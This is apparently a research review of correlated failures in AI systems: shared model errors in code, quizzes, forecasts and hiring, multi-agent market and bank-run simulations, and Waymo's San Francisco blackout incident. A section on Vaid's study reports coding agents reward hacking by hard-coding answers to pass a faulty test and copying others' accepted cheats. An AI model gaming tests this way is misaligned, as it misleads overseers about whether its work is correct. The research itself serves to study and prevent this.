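One missile program is a narrow basis for a conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, ran the rest on about thirty tests per problem, and simulated votes among three or five programs.

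Voting among five programs raised reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. With three programs, it achieved 43%.

When every program in the vote came from the same model, the share of the possible gain captured fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Varying the language or the prompt mattered much less than varying the model. Some pairs of models did considerably better than average. One such pair, OpenAI's publicly downloadable GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 0.69 of the possible gain with five programs.

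Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. A buyer who compared only which tests each program failed could therefore overestimate how different two programs are.

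The study left out the largest models, partly because of cost. It also used contest problems, which are much clearer than most real work. Nogueira and colleagues consider this clarity a best case for independence. If programs fail together even when the instructions are precise, vaguer instructions are unlikely to make their failures more independent.

### Giving the same wrong answer

When two models make different mistakes on a question, their disagreement can alert someone to the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They studied more than 350 models on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests.

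On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both missed. The actual models did so on 60%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, most questions had ten options. Chance agreement was 12.7%, and actual agreement was 42.3%.

Two models agreed more if they had the same developer or the same basic architecture. On the larger leaderboard, each factor added about seven or eight percentage points to their agreement. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. If that trend continued, better models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes would be common to all suppliers.

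The same overlap affects the common practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

These models are now old, and newer results are more mixed. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on analogies in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, and those that erred on a question again tended to pick the same wrong option. But on Nogueira and colleagues' contest problems, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, the opposite of Kim's result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared leading models on 62 tasks. The deviations of one group of models correlated at 0.90, while those of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12, or 0.09 after adjusting for question difficulty. Sixty-two tasks are too few for a precise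 estimate, but some leading models seem to have quite different weaknesses.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose interviewees at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

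Random choice is a harsh standard, though, because competent recruiters would agree to some extent about who is unsuitable. The simulation also leaves out that a firm goes further down its list when its favourite candidates take other jobs.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms made their worst hires when they all used the same model. They made their best hires when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but accuracy mattered more than diversity in this simulation. Applicants who found jobs did best by their own preferences when all the firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory had predicted.

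Applicants also gained less from sending more applications when firms all used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. The results for firms are the least certain because they depend on Kim and colleagues' own ratings of 450 résumé-job pairs.

### Forecasts and estimates

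Different AI models make strongly correlated errors in forecasting, where they might be expected to judge more independently because the outcomes of future events can't be in their training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

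The 0.77 figure is hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%. Their errors are −0.6 and −0.4 when the event happens, and 0.4 and 0.6 when it doesn't. The errors are perfectly correlated, although the forecasters never agree and may have no flaw in common. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from the unpredictability of the events, but not all of it can, since the human forecasters on Metaculus were much more accurate on the same questions.

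Some answers may also have been in the training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks, but removing them left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had started to copy the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out such copying.

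Begin and colleagues built artificial prediction markets in which AI agents bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Those questions have settled answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about real forecasting. Its advantage is that the researchers knew the correct answers in advance and could vary the agents. As noted earlier, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Markets with forty agents running on one model did no better than markets with five.

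Begin and colleagues also tested a possible cause of the correlation, preference optimisation, which is a stage of training in which a model learns to produce the kinds of answer that evaluators prefer. They compared versions of one model before and after this stage. The correlation between its runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is fairly good evidence that such training makes one model's runs more alike, but it does not show whether the training makes different companies' models more alike.

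The largest and most recent of these experiments, reported in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Errors correlated at 0.906 between answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

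All the models in this experiment also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. When copies of a model debated their answers for three rounds, disagreement within a team fell by 93%, but the error its members shared barely changed. An organisation that checked only for agreement would have wrongly concluded that the debate had worked.

### Correlation without a shared flaw

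Models can fail together even if nothing in their design or training connects them. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that differences in how hard questions are can be enough to make failures coincide. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that four models' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.40 to 0.52, and interprets this as a sign that the models find the same questions difficult, though the same correlations could also be read as a sign of monoculture.

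*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examined how much this choice matters, using data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) It used a method from exam research that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then predicts how often each model will be right. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

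But allowing for difficulty can hide a real monoculture, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed independent. Their similarity reappeared when the data included other companies' models, which showed that the questions weren't hard for every model. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

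Jo and colleagues could not settle whether the models on the smaller leaderboard form a monoculture. On the larger one, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers and families better than they matched any skill, such as mathematics. The researchers conclude that some real monoculture exists there.

When a clinic's AI model and its backup fail together, the patient gets the wrong advice whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If both models learned the error from the same faulty text, a model with different training data might avoid it. A third model won't help if the message is too vague for anyone to judge, and the clinic should instead ask the patient for more information.

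An ambiguous specification can also make programs seem to fail together. In the missile task, Ron and colleagues found that two conditions did not make clear which of two angles to compare. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. A program that used one reading was counted as failing only because the reference program used the other. But this affected only a few versions, and the mistake with the circles was a real error.

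Faulty answer keys could inflate measured agreement more when the models tested are very accurate. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, the key is wrong for 20 of them, and two models make independent mistakes. If each model is truly right 60% of the time, they give the same answer on about 35% of the questions marked wrong for both, close to the chance rate of 33%. If each is truly right 95% of the time, that figure rises to about 87%, because accurate models make so few real mistakes together that most of the questions marked wrong for both are ones they both got right.

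Errors in the answer key could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models have more similar errors, but they seem unlikely to explain correlated errors in general. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' common error by only about 5%.

### Does mixing suppliers help?

Mixing models usually reduces joint errors, but by much less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of the questions. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between different models, at which both would be wrong on about 17%. They measured 0.68 between two runs of one model, at which both runs would be wrong on about 23%.

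The difference is more useful if people treat disagreement as a warning. In the same example, a second run of the same model disagrees with about 22% of the first run's errors, while a different model disagrees with about 42%. A clinic that sent every disagreement to a nurse would therefore catch nearly twice as many errors by using a second supplier's model instead of running the same model twice. It would still miss more than half, and a nurse who took agreement as proof that an answer was correct might miss them too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns of this risk and suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar case as a possible sign of trouble.

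Combining models to beat the best single model is harder. Nogueira and colleagues' strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the better of the two reached 0.98 alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used one of those models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best one-model team. Voting could not improve on the 27 versions of the missile program that never failed.

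But a buyer often doesn't know which model is best for its work. The version with 10,469 failures had passed the same 200 acceptance tests as the good versions, and a vote would have protected a buyer who happened to choose it. Voting is therefore a reasonable precaution for buyers who can't test the models thoroughly, though it is a poor substitute for thorough testing.

A regulator has a further reason to favour mixing models, because a country whose clinics use several is less exposed to a mistake peculiar to one of them. The size of the benefit depends on which models the clinics use, since the overlap in errors varies so much from pair to pair. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboards publish error correlations alongside accuracy. This would take very little extra work, because the leaderboards already have every model's answers.

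None of these experiments tested outages. A second supplier on a separate cloud could work well as a backup when the first goes down, even if their models make many of the same mistakes.

### What benchmarks cannot show about failures in use

A correlation measured on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, applies only to that mix of questions. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size. Models could therefore fail together more often in a clinic that sees many unusual cases than on the benchmark, and less often in one that handles mostly routine messages.

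The experiments also mostly tested models or programs on their own, whereas a model in use is only one part of a product. Different local rules can make failures less similar across clinics that share a model, and a shared records system could make failures more similar across clinics that use different models.

Researchers usually test one version of each model and record which questions it gets wrong. They can't tell from this whether a thousand clinics would fail on the same afternoon, because that depends on when providers release updates and how quickly someone notices a fault.

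No practical test can measure how often very rare failures occur. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two systems each failed once in 100,000 cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion cases. A tester would need to run about 30 billion cases without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that.

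Researchers have tested some commercial products, but they had to use standard datasets. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of text, image and speech systems from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others between 2020 and 2022. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Improvements to one system mostly helped people whom the other systems already served well.

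The same team examined three models that classify pictures of skin conditions. On darker skin, the models were right or wrong together more often than expected, and on lighter skin slightly less often. The team found no such difference between skin tones in the judgements of two dermatologists. It could not say how the joint failures of the commercial systems had affected people, because it did not know where those systems were used or who relied on them.

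## Simulations of many AI agents acting at once

Researchers place many AI agents in a simulated market, bank or work team and let each agent respond to what the others do. In a market, each sale lowers the price that other traders see, so similar decisions can reinforce one another. Benchmark questions don't capture this effect because a model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. Most of this work concerns finance, where a researcher can set the true value of a share and measure how far its price differs from that value.

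### AI traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues first tested seven models separately on 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. Any competent trader buys when the price is below the estimated value, so agreement on that isn't worrying. The researchers therefore worked out how strongly each model usually responded to the gap, subtracted that response from its trades, and compared the remainders. For example, if a model would usually buy 20 shares at a given gap but buys 26, the remainder is six.

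The remainders were more strongly correlated between models with greater capability, meaning general knowledge and reasoning rather than skill at trading. After controlling for capability, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

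The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could affect more than a quarter of the data. The paper lists capability scores for eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven came from that list, only three pairs shared a provider, which is far too few to rule out an effect. Most of the models were also small.

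The researchers then simulated a market for a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through, and fell to $90 after another third. Some traders were AI agents that all ran the same model, and the rest placed random orders. The market price rose when traders wanted to buy more than sell, and fell when they wanted to sell more than buy.

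With accurate information, the market worked better the more AI traders it had. They bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive, which pushed the price towards its true value. When every trader was an AI agent, the average error in the price was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. Random traders are easy to beat, but the result shows that similar behaviour is not harmful in itself.

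In another version, every agent read the same eight comments about the share in each round. Mixed comments did little harm, but when all eight asserted that the agents' estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high, adding AI traders made the market worse. With only AI traders, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Suppose the share is worth $120 and sells for $100. An agent should buy, but one that believes the comments will value the share at about $92 to $96 and sell. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were mixed, but only 42% to 68% did when they were false, depending on the model.

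The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each of these conditions only three times, compared with five times for each condition with accurate information. Each market used a single AI model, so the results can't show whether mixing models would have helped. It might not have helped much, because the shared cause was the commentary rather than the model.

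### Learning to run from a bank

A bank run can start simply because depositors expect one another to withdraw. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates the same problem in a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are AI agents. Each agent can redeem its share for 1 now or stay for a later return. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the extra cost. If the fund's investments will grow by 20%, an agent that stays receives 1.20 when nobody redeems, 1.00 when 20 others do, and 0.79 when all 29 other agents do. In that case, its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best if the investments will lose money, and staying is best if they will grow by more than about 53%.

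Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. One was a simple program that learns by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. The other was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that received a description of the situation and made a single decision.

The simple learners were prone to runs when the fund's investments could fail completely. If the fund has an 80% chance of paying 2 and a 20% chance of paying nothing, staying is worth 1.60 on average, provided the others stay too. Each time a learner stays, it moves its estimate of that value a tenth of the way towards what it just received. Five failures in a row would lower an accurate estimate of 1.60 to 0.94, and the learner would then prefer the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. Once it starts redeeming, it rarely sees the good outcomes that would correct its estimate. All the learners could therefore end up redeeming even when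 staying was the better choice regardless of what the others did. When the researchers made failures less costly without changing the average return, the learners redeemed much less often.

The language models calculated the average return, so the chance of failure barely affected their decisions. They all redeemed when the investments were poor and all stayed when the investments were good. When the investments were in between, the agents made different choices, even though all 30 ran the same model with the same instructions. Some predicted that the rest would stay, while others planned for the worst case. This made the outcome less extreme than a full run but harder to predict.

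Whether language models act alike seems to depend on whether they share a reason to act, which would reconcile this result with Ross and colleagues' finding of similar behaviour even among different models. In Ross's market, the false commentary gave every agent the same reason to sell. Anand's language models also acted alike when one choice was clearly best. They disagreed only when the best choice depended on a guess about the other agents and the models' instructions gave them no basis for that guess.

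Another of Anand's results fits this explanation. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects, the models all adopted the same kind of rule of redeeming if the estimate fell below a certain level. The extra uncertainty made them more consistent because it gave them a common way to reason about one another.

DeepSeek's language models may be less prone to bank runs than those from other companies. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated bank whose fifteen depositors decided in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank failed in 27 of 35 simulations (77%). It survived all five with DeepSeek's model and failed in all five with each of four others, including two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. But DeepSeek's model did no better than most in a related game, in which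 lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans. The company defaulted in all five simulations with that model.

Unlike Anand's language models, these depositors could see the bank weaken as others withdrew. Fu and colleagues found that early, binding promises to stay could stop a run. When depositors could form a coalition whose members could not withdraw without notice, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Letting the bank pay depositors to stay was less effective, partly because the payments added to its debts.

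These results don't show that language models are safer than simple learners in general. Simple learners may also matter more than language models for now. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues' summary of their work, cites an estimate that trading based on machine learning already makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure covers many methods besides Q-learning, so a regulator would need to know which ones firms use.

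### Similar views and synchronised actions

Suppose a million people have AI agents that manage their savings, and all the agents come to prefer bank shares to oil shares. Oil shares fall and bank shares rise, both sharply, but the market as a whole hardly changes, because the agents use the money from selling oil shares to buy bank shares.

Now suppose the agents disagree about banks and oil but all follow the same safety rule, which is to sell shares when prices become too volatile. If volatility rises to twice the rule's limit, an agent that holds $60,000 in shares sells half of them. A million agents do the same on the same day, and the whole market falls. The selling makes prices even more volatile, which can trigger further sales.

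Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, built a simulation to separate the effects of similar views from those of synchronised actions. Each simulated agent forms a view of every share, chooses a portfolio, applies a risk rule and trades. Half of the agents have a volatility rule like the one above, and 30% have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss.

Kohli based many of the settings on real data. The underlying share prices come from 8,312 days of trading in 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents replace their holdings about once a year, a little more often than ordinary households do. In the main version, they manage 5% of the market.

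The agents' views are very similar. The average correlation between two clients' views is (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H), where:

- h is the part of the variation in views that is specific to each client, which Kohli sets at 0.4.
- c is the part of the remaining variation that all AI providers share. Kohli sets it at 0.48, based on the correlation floor that Ross and colleagues estimated.
- H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.66 for AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use.

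The correlation comes to about 0.49, so the views of any number of clients provide only about as much information as those of two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that number only to about 3.5. These figures are no more certain than Ross's experiment with seven models, which supplied the value of c.

But the similarity of views had little effect on extreme falls in the whole market. In the main version, the agents' own trading lowered the market by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Dividing the clients among ten equal providers made no measurable difference to extreme falls, whereas changes to how the agents sold reduced them a lot:

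| Change | Effect on extreme market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | None measurable |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limiting the agents' total trading once it passes a threshold | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The three changes to rules and trading together | 63% smaller |

Under the different rules, every client still had protection against losses, but the agents no longer all sold at the same moment. The best change depended on which rule caused the selling. Varying the rules worked best when agents reacted to volatility, because they all see volatility at once. Spreading out the trades worked best when agents reacted to their own losses, because slower selling reduced those losses and so triggered fewer further sales. None of these changes had a measurable cost for clients.

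Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents managing 10% of the market. In 2020, the market fell by 39.7% without the agents, and they deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. With all three changes, they deepened it by only about 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller than without them.

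The finding about providers depends heavily on how Kohli designed the agents. They are sets of formulas, not language models, and their risk rules stay the same whichever provider they use, so changing providers can't make the rules less alike. If language models controlled when the agents moved everything into cash, the choice of provider might matter much more.

Another of Kohli's tests supports this concern. When false news affected only the dominant provider, which served 80% of the agents, those agents' selling lowered the market by about 1.05%. When it affected one of ten equal providers, the market fell by only 0.19%. When it reached every provider, the market fell by over 1.2%, whether one provider dominated or all ten were equal. Having several providers therefore helps protect against a fault in one of them, but not when all the agents receive the same bad information or follow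 the same rule.

Mixing models can also create instability. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 language models in a simulated asset market. Price bubbles sometimes formed in mixed groups even though only a minority of the agents were prone to bubbles by themselves. The more advanced models adapted to the others' behavior, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

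A supervisor who watched only provider concentration could miss the danger from synchronised selling. Kohli simulated 240 economies with different settings and tried to predict the extreme falls in each one from its earlier history. An index based on the agents' combined trades, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in these falls across the economies that Kohli had set aside for testing. Provider concentration explained none of it. Ordinary volatility would also have been a poor warning, since it barely changed when the agents managed 15% of the market.

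The distinction also applies outside finance. If the software at a thousand clinics switches to the same backup provider after exactly 30 seconds without a reply, the clinics will all switch together, even if their AI models have nothing in common. Varying the delay would spread out the load, but it would not stop every model from recommending the same wrong dose, because that problem comes from similar views.

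### Cheating that spreads between agents

Ross's traders and Kohli's investors failed together because they had the same information or rules. Agents can also fail together because one reacts to what another has done. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank with language models as depositors. Distress spread through social connections to First Republic, a bank with different finances. Depositors there withdrew at a rate of 40%, and that bank failed too.

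*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives much more detailed evidence of this kind of contagion. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Suppose a program has to add two numbers, and the faulty test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits a correct program that fails the test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 for 2 + 2. The instructions explicitly forbade this kind of cheating.

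Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that difference could have come from the problems themselves, since a problem that is easy to cheat on would lead to more cheating and also put more cheats in the record. Vaid therefore ran a separate experiment that controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model and the task stayed the same in each comparison, so the increase must have come from seeing the cheat.

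To find out how far cheating could spread, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. No work was labelled as accepted. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

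The comparison between neighbours probably overstates the effect somewhat. Some networks included warnings, which reduced cheating throughout those networks, so agents in networks without them were more likely both to have a cheating neighbour and to cheat. Contagion also depended on the task, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem.

The agents' behaviour also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread of cheating, because some agents would not pass it on. Vaid did not test mixed networks, however, and all twelve networks used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

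Rejecting cheats did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. They may have copied the cheat because they learned a working method from it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, agents often gave that as their reason for copying it, so approval seems to have encouraged more cheating by acting as permission.

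Warnings worked better when they came early. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater's work. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

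All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Real teams of agents may have fewer chances to cheat, or better checks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread between agents, though they may already have been inclined to it.

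Of all the simulation results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the product view. A developer who tested one agent alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and had no reason to expect 94%. But a broader product test could have found the problem by showing the agent other agents' work, as Vaid recommends. The experiments therefore support testing agents in groups more strongly than they support assessing every deployment in a country together.

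### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible. Several have shown that agents that behave well alone can cause harm together without being instructed to, which was reasonable to doubt before these experiments.

Researchers can also use a simulation to find out which remedy acts on which mechanism, by running the same market twice and changing only one thing. These comparisons may be more reliable than estimates of how large the danger is. In Kohli's simulation, the extreme fall grew from 0.62% to 2.16% as the agents' share of the market rose from 1% to 15%. But the three changes together reduced extreme falls by between 59% and 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried.

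A simulation can't establish how often the mechanism will cause a real failure. Fu and colleagues deliberately set up a bank that would survive if depositors stayed but could fail if they left. Their 77% failure rate is for that bank, and they say their results are not forecasts. Kohli left out investors who might buy when the agents sell, and who could make a fall smaller or larger. *Agentic Trading* (2026) sensibly treats such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses about markets.

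To estimate a real-world rate, researchers would need to know how much money AI agents control, which rules they follow and how quickly people intervene. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that measured herding among them in live markets. The experimental evidence is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information.

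## Records of real disruptions

Only a real disruption shows which component people actually shared, whether their fallback worked and how long recovery took. One of the best-documented cases involves cars.

### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer.

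Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and the remote staff fell behind. Cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

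Some invented figures show how easily this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every two hours on a normal day, and each request takes a remote worker 30 seconds. Ten workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, three times the 400 they receive. In a blackout, each moving car sends 2.4 requests an hour, which would total 1,920 if every car kept moving, so a queue forms. The queue grows until about 300 cars are standing still. The other 500 then send 1,200 requests an hour, which the workers can answer, and each car waits about 15 minutes. Twenty workers could answer 2,400 requests an hour, so hardly any car would wait long.

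Every car relied on the same remote staff as a fallback, so their overload became a common cause of failure. Waymo hasn't said how close the staff normally were to their limit. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

SFCTA also reports that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure almost certainly comes from the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo reported to the commission. It can't be a count of cars, because only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

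The fullest account of the harm is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the substation fire had to move another Waymo out of the road, and a third blocked a fire crew heading to a different fire. One city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

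Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. They were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. The city received the most reports about the cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had suspended its service by then, but that didn't clear the cars already in the street.

The blackout would have disrupted transport even without robotaxis. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the Bay Area's trains and the city's light rail also had to cut service, and SFMTA concedes that the effects of the blackout are hard to separate from those of the cars. But a human driver at a dark junction doesn't have to wait for an answer from an office that hundreds of other drivers are contacting at the same time.

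Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was apparently an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having problems. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith's early analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, offered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the remote workers' advice, or Waymo might have sorted requests poorly once they exceeded its capacity. Waymo's later account of a backlog best fits the last explanation.

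Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A worker who answers the oldest request first may tell a car to move while it is still blocked.

A test of one Waymo at one junction with its traffic lights out would probably have missed the problem, because help normally came quickly. But Waymo could have found it by simulating all its cars needing help at once. Like Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, the incident is mainly a reason to test systems in groups.

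Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. Because the cars share the same driving software, an update can reach all of them, which is much easier than retraining a city's human drivers. It is less clear how the fleet would cope with a different emergency. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and Smith pointed out that the cars could not have received remote help without wireless communications.

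### Average safety and correlated failure

Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway near Burlingame on 5 November 2026 (AP, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there were no collisions.

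That same month, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure is consistent with the events on the freeway and in the blackout because it covers only injury crashes. If every robotaxi in a city stalled for an evening without hitting anything, the figure would stay the same, even if ambulances couldn't get through.

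The figure is an average over miles, whereas correlated failure depends on how many cars fail at the same time. A fleet can be much safer per mile than human drivers and still be more prone to simultaneous failures. The average matters most to a passenger choosing how to get home, but an evening with hundreds of blocked junctions may matter more to a fire department than a modest change in the number of crashes.

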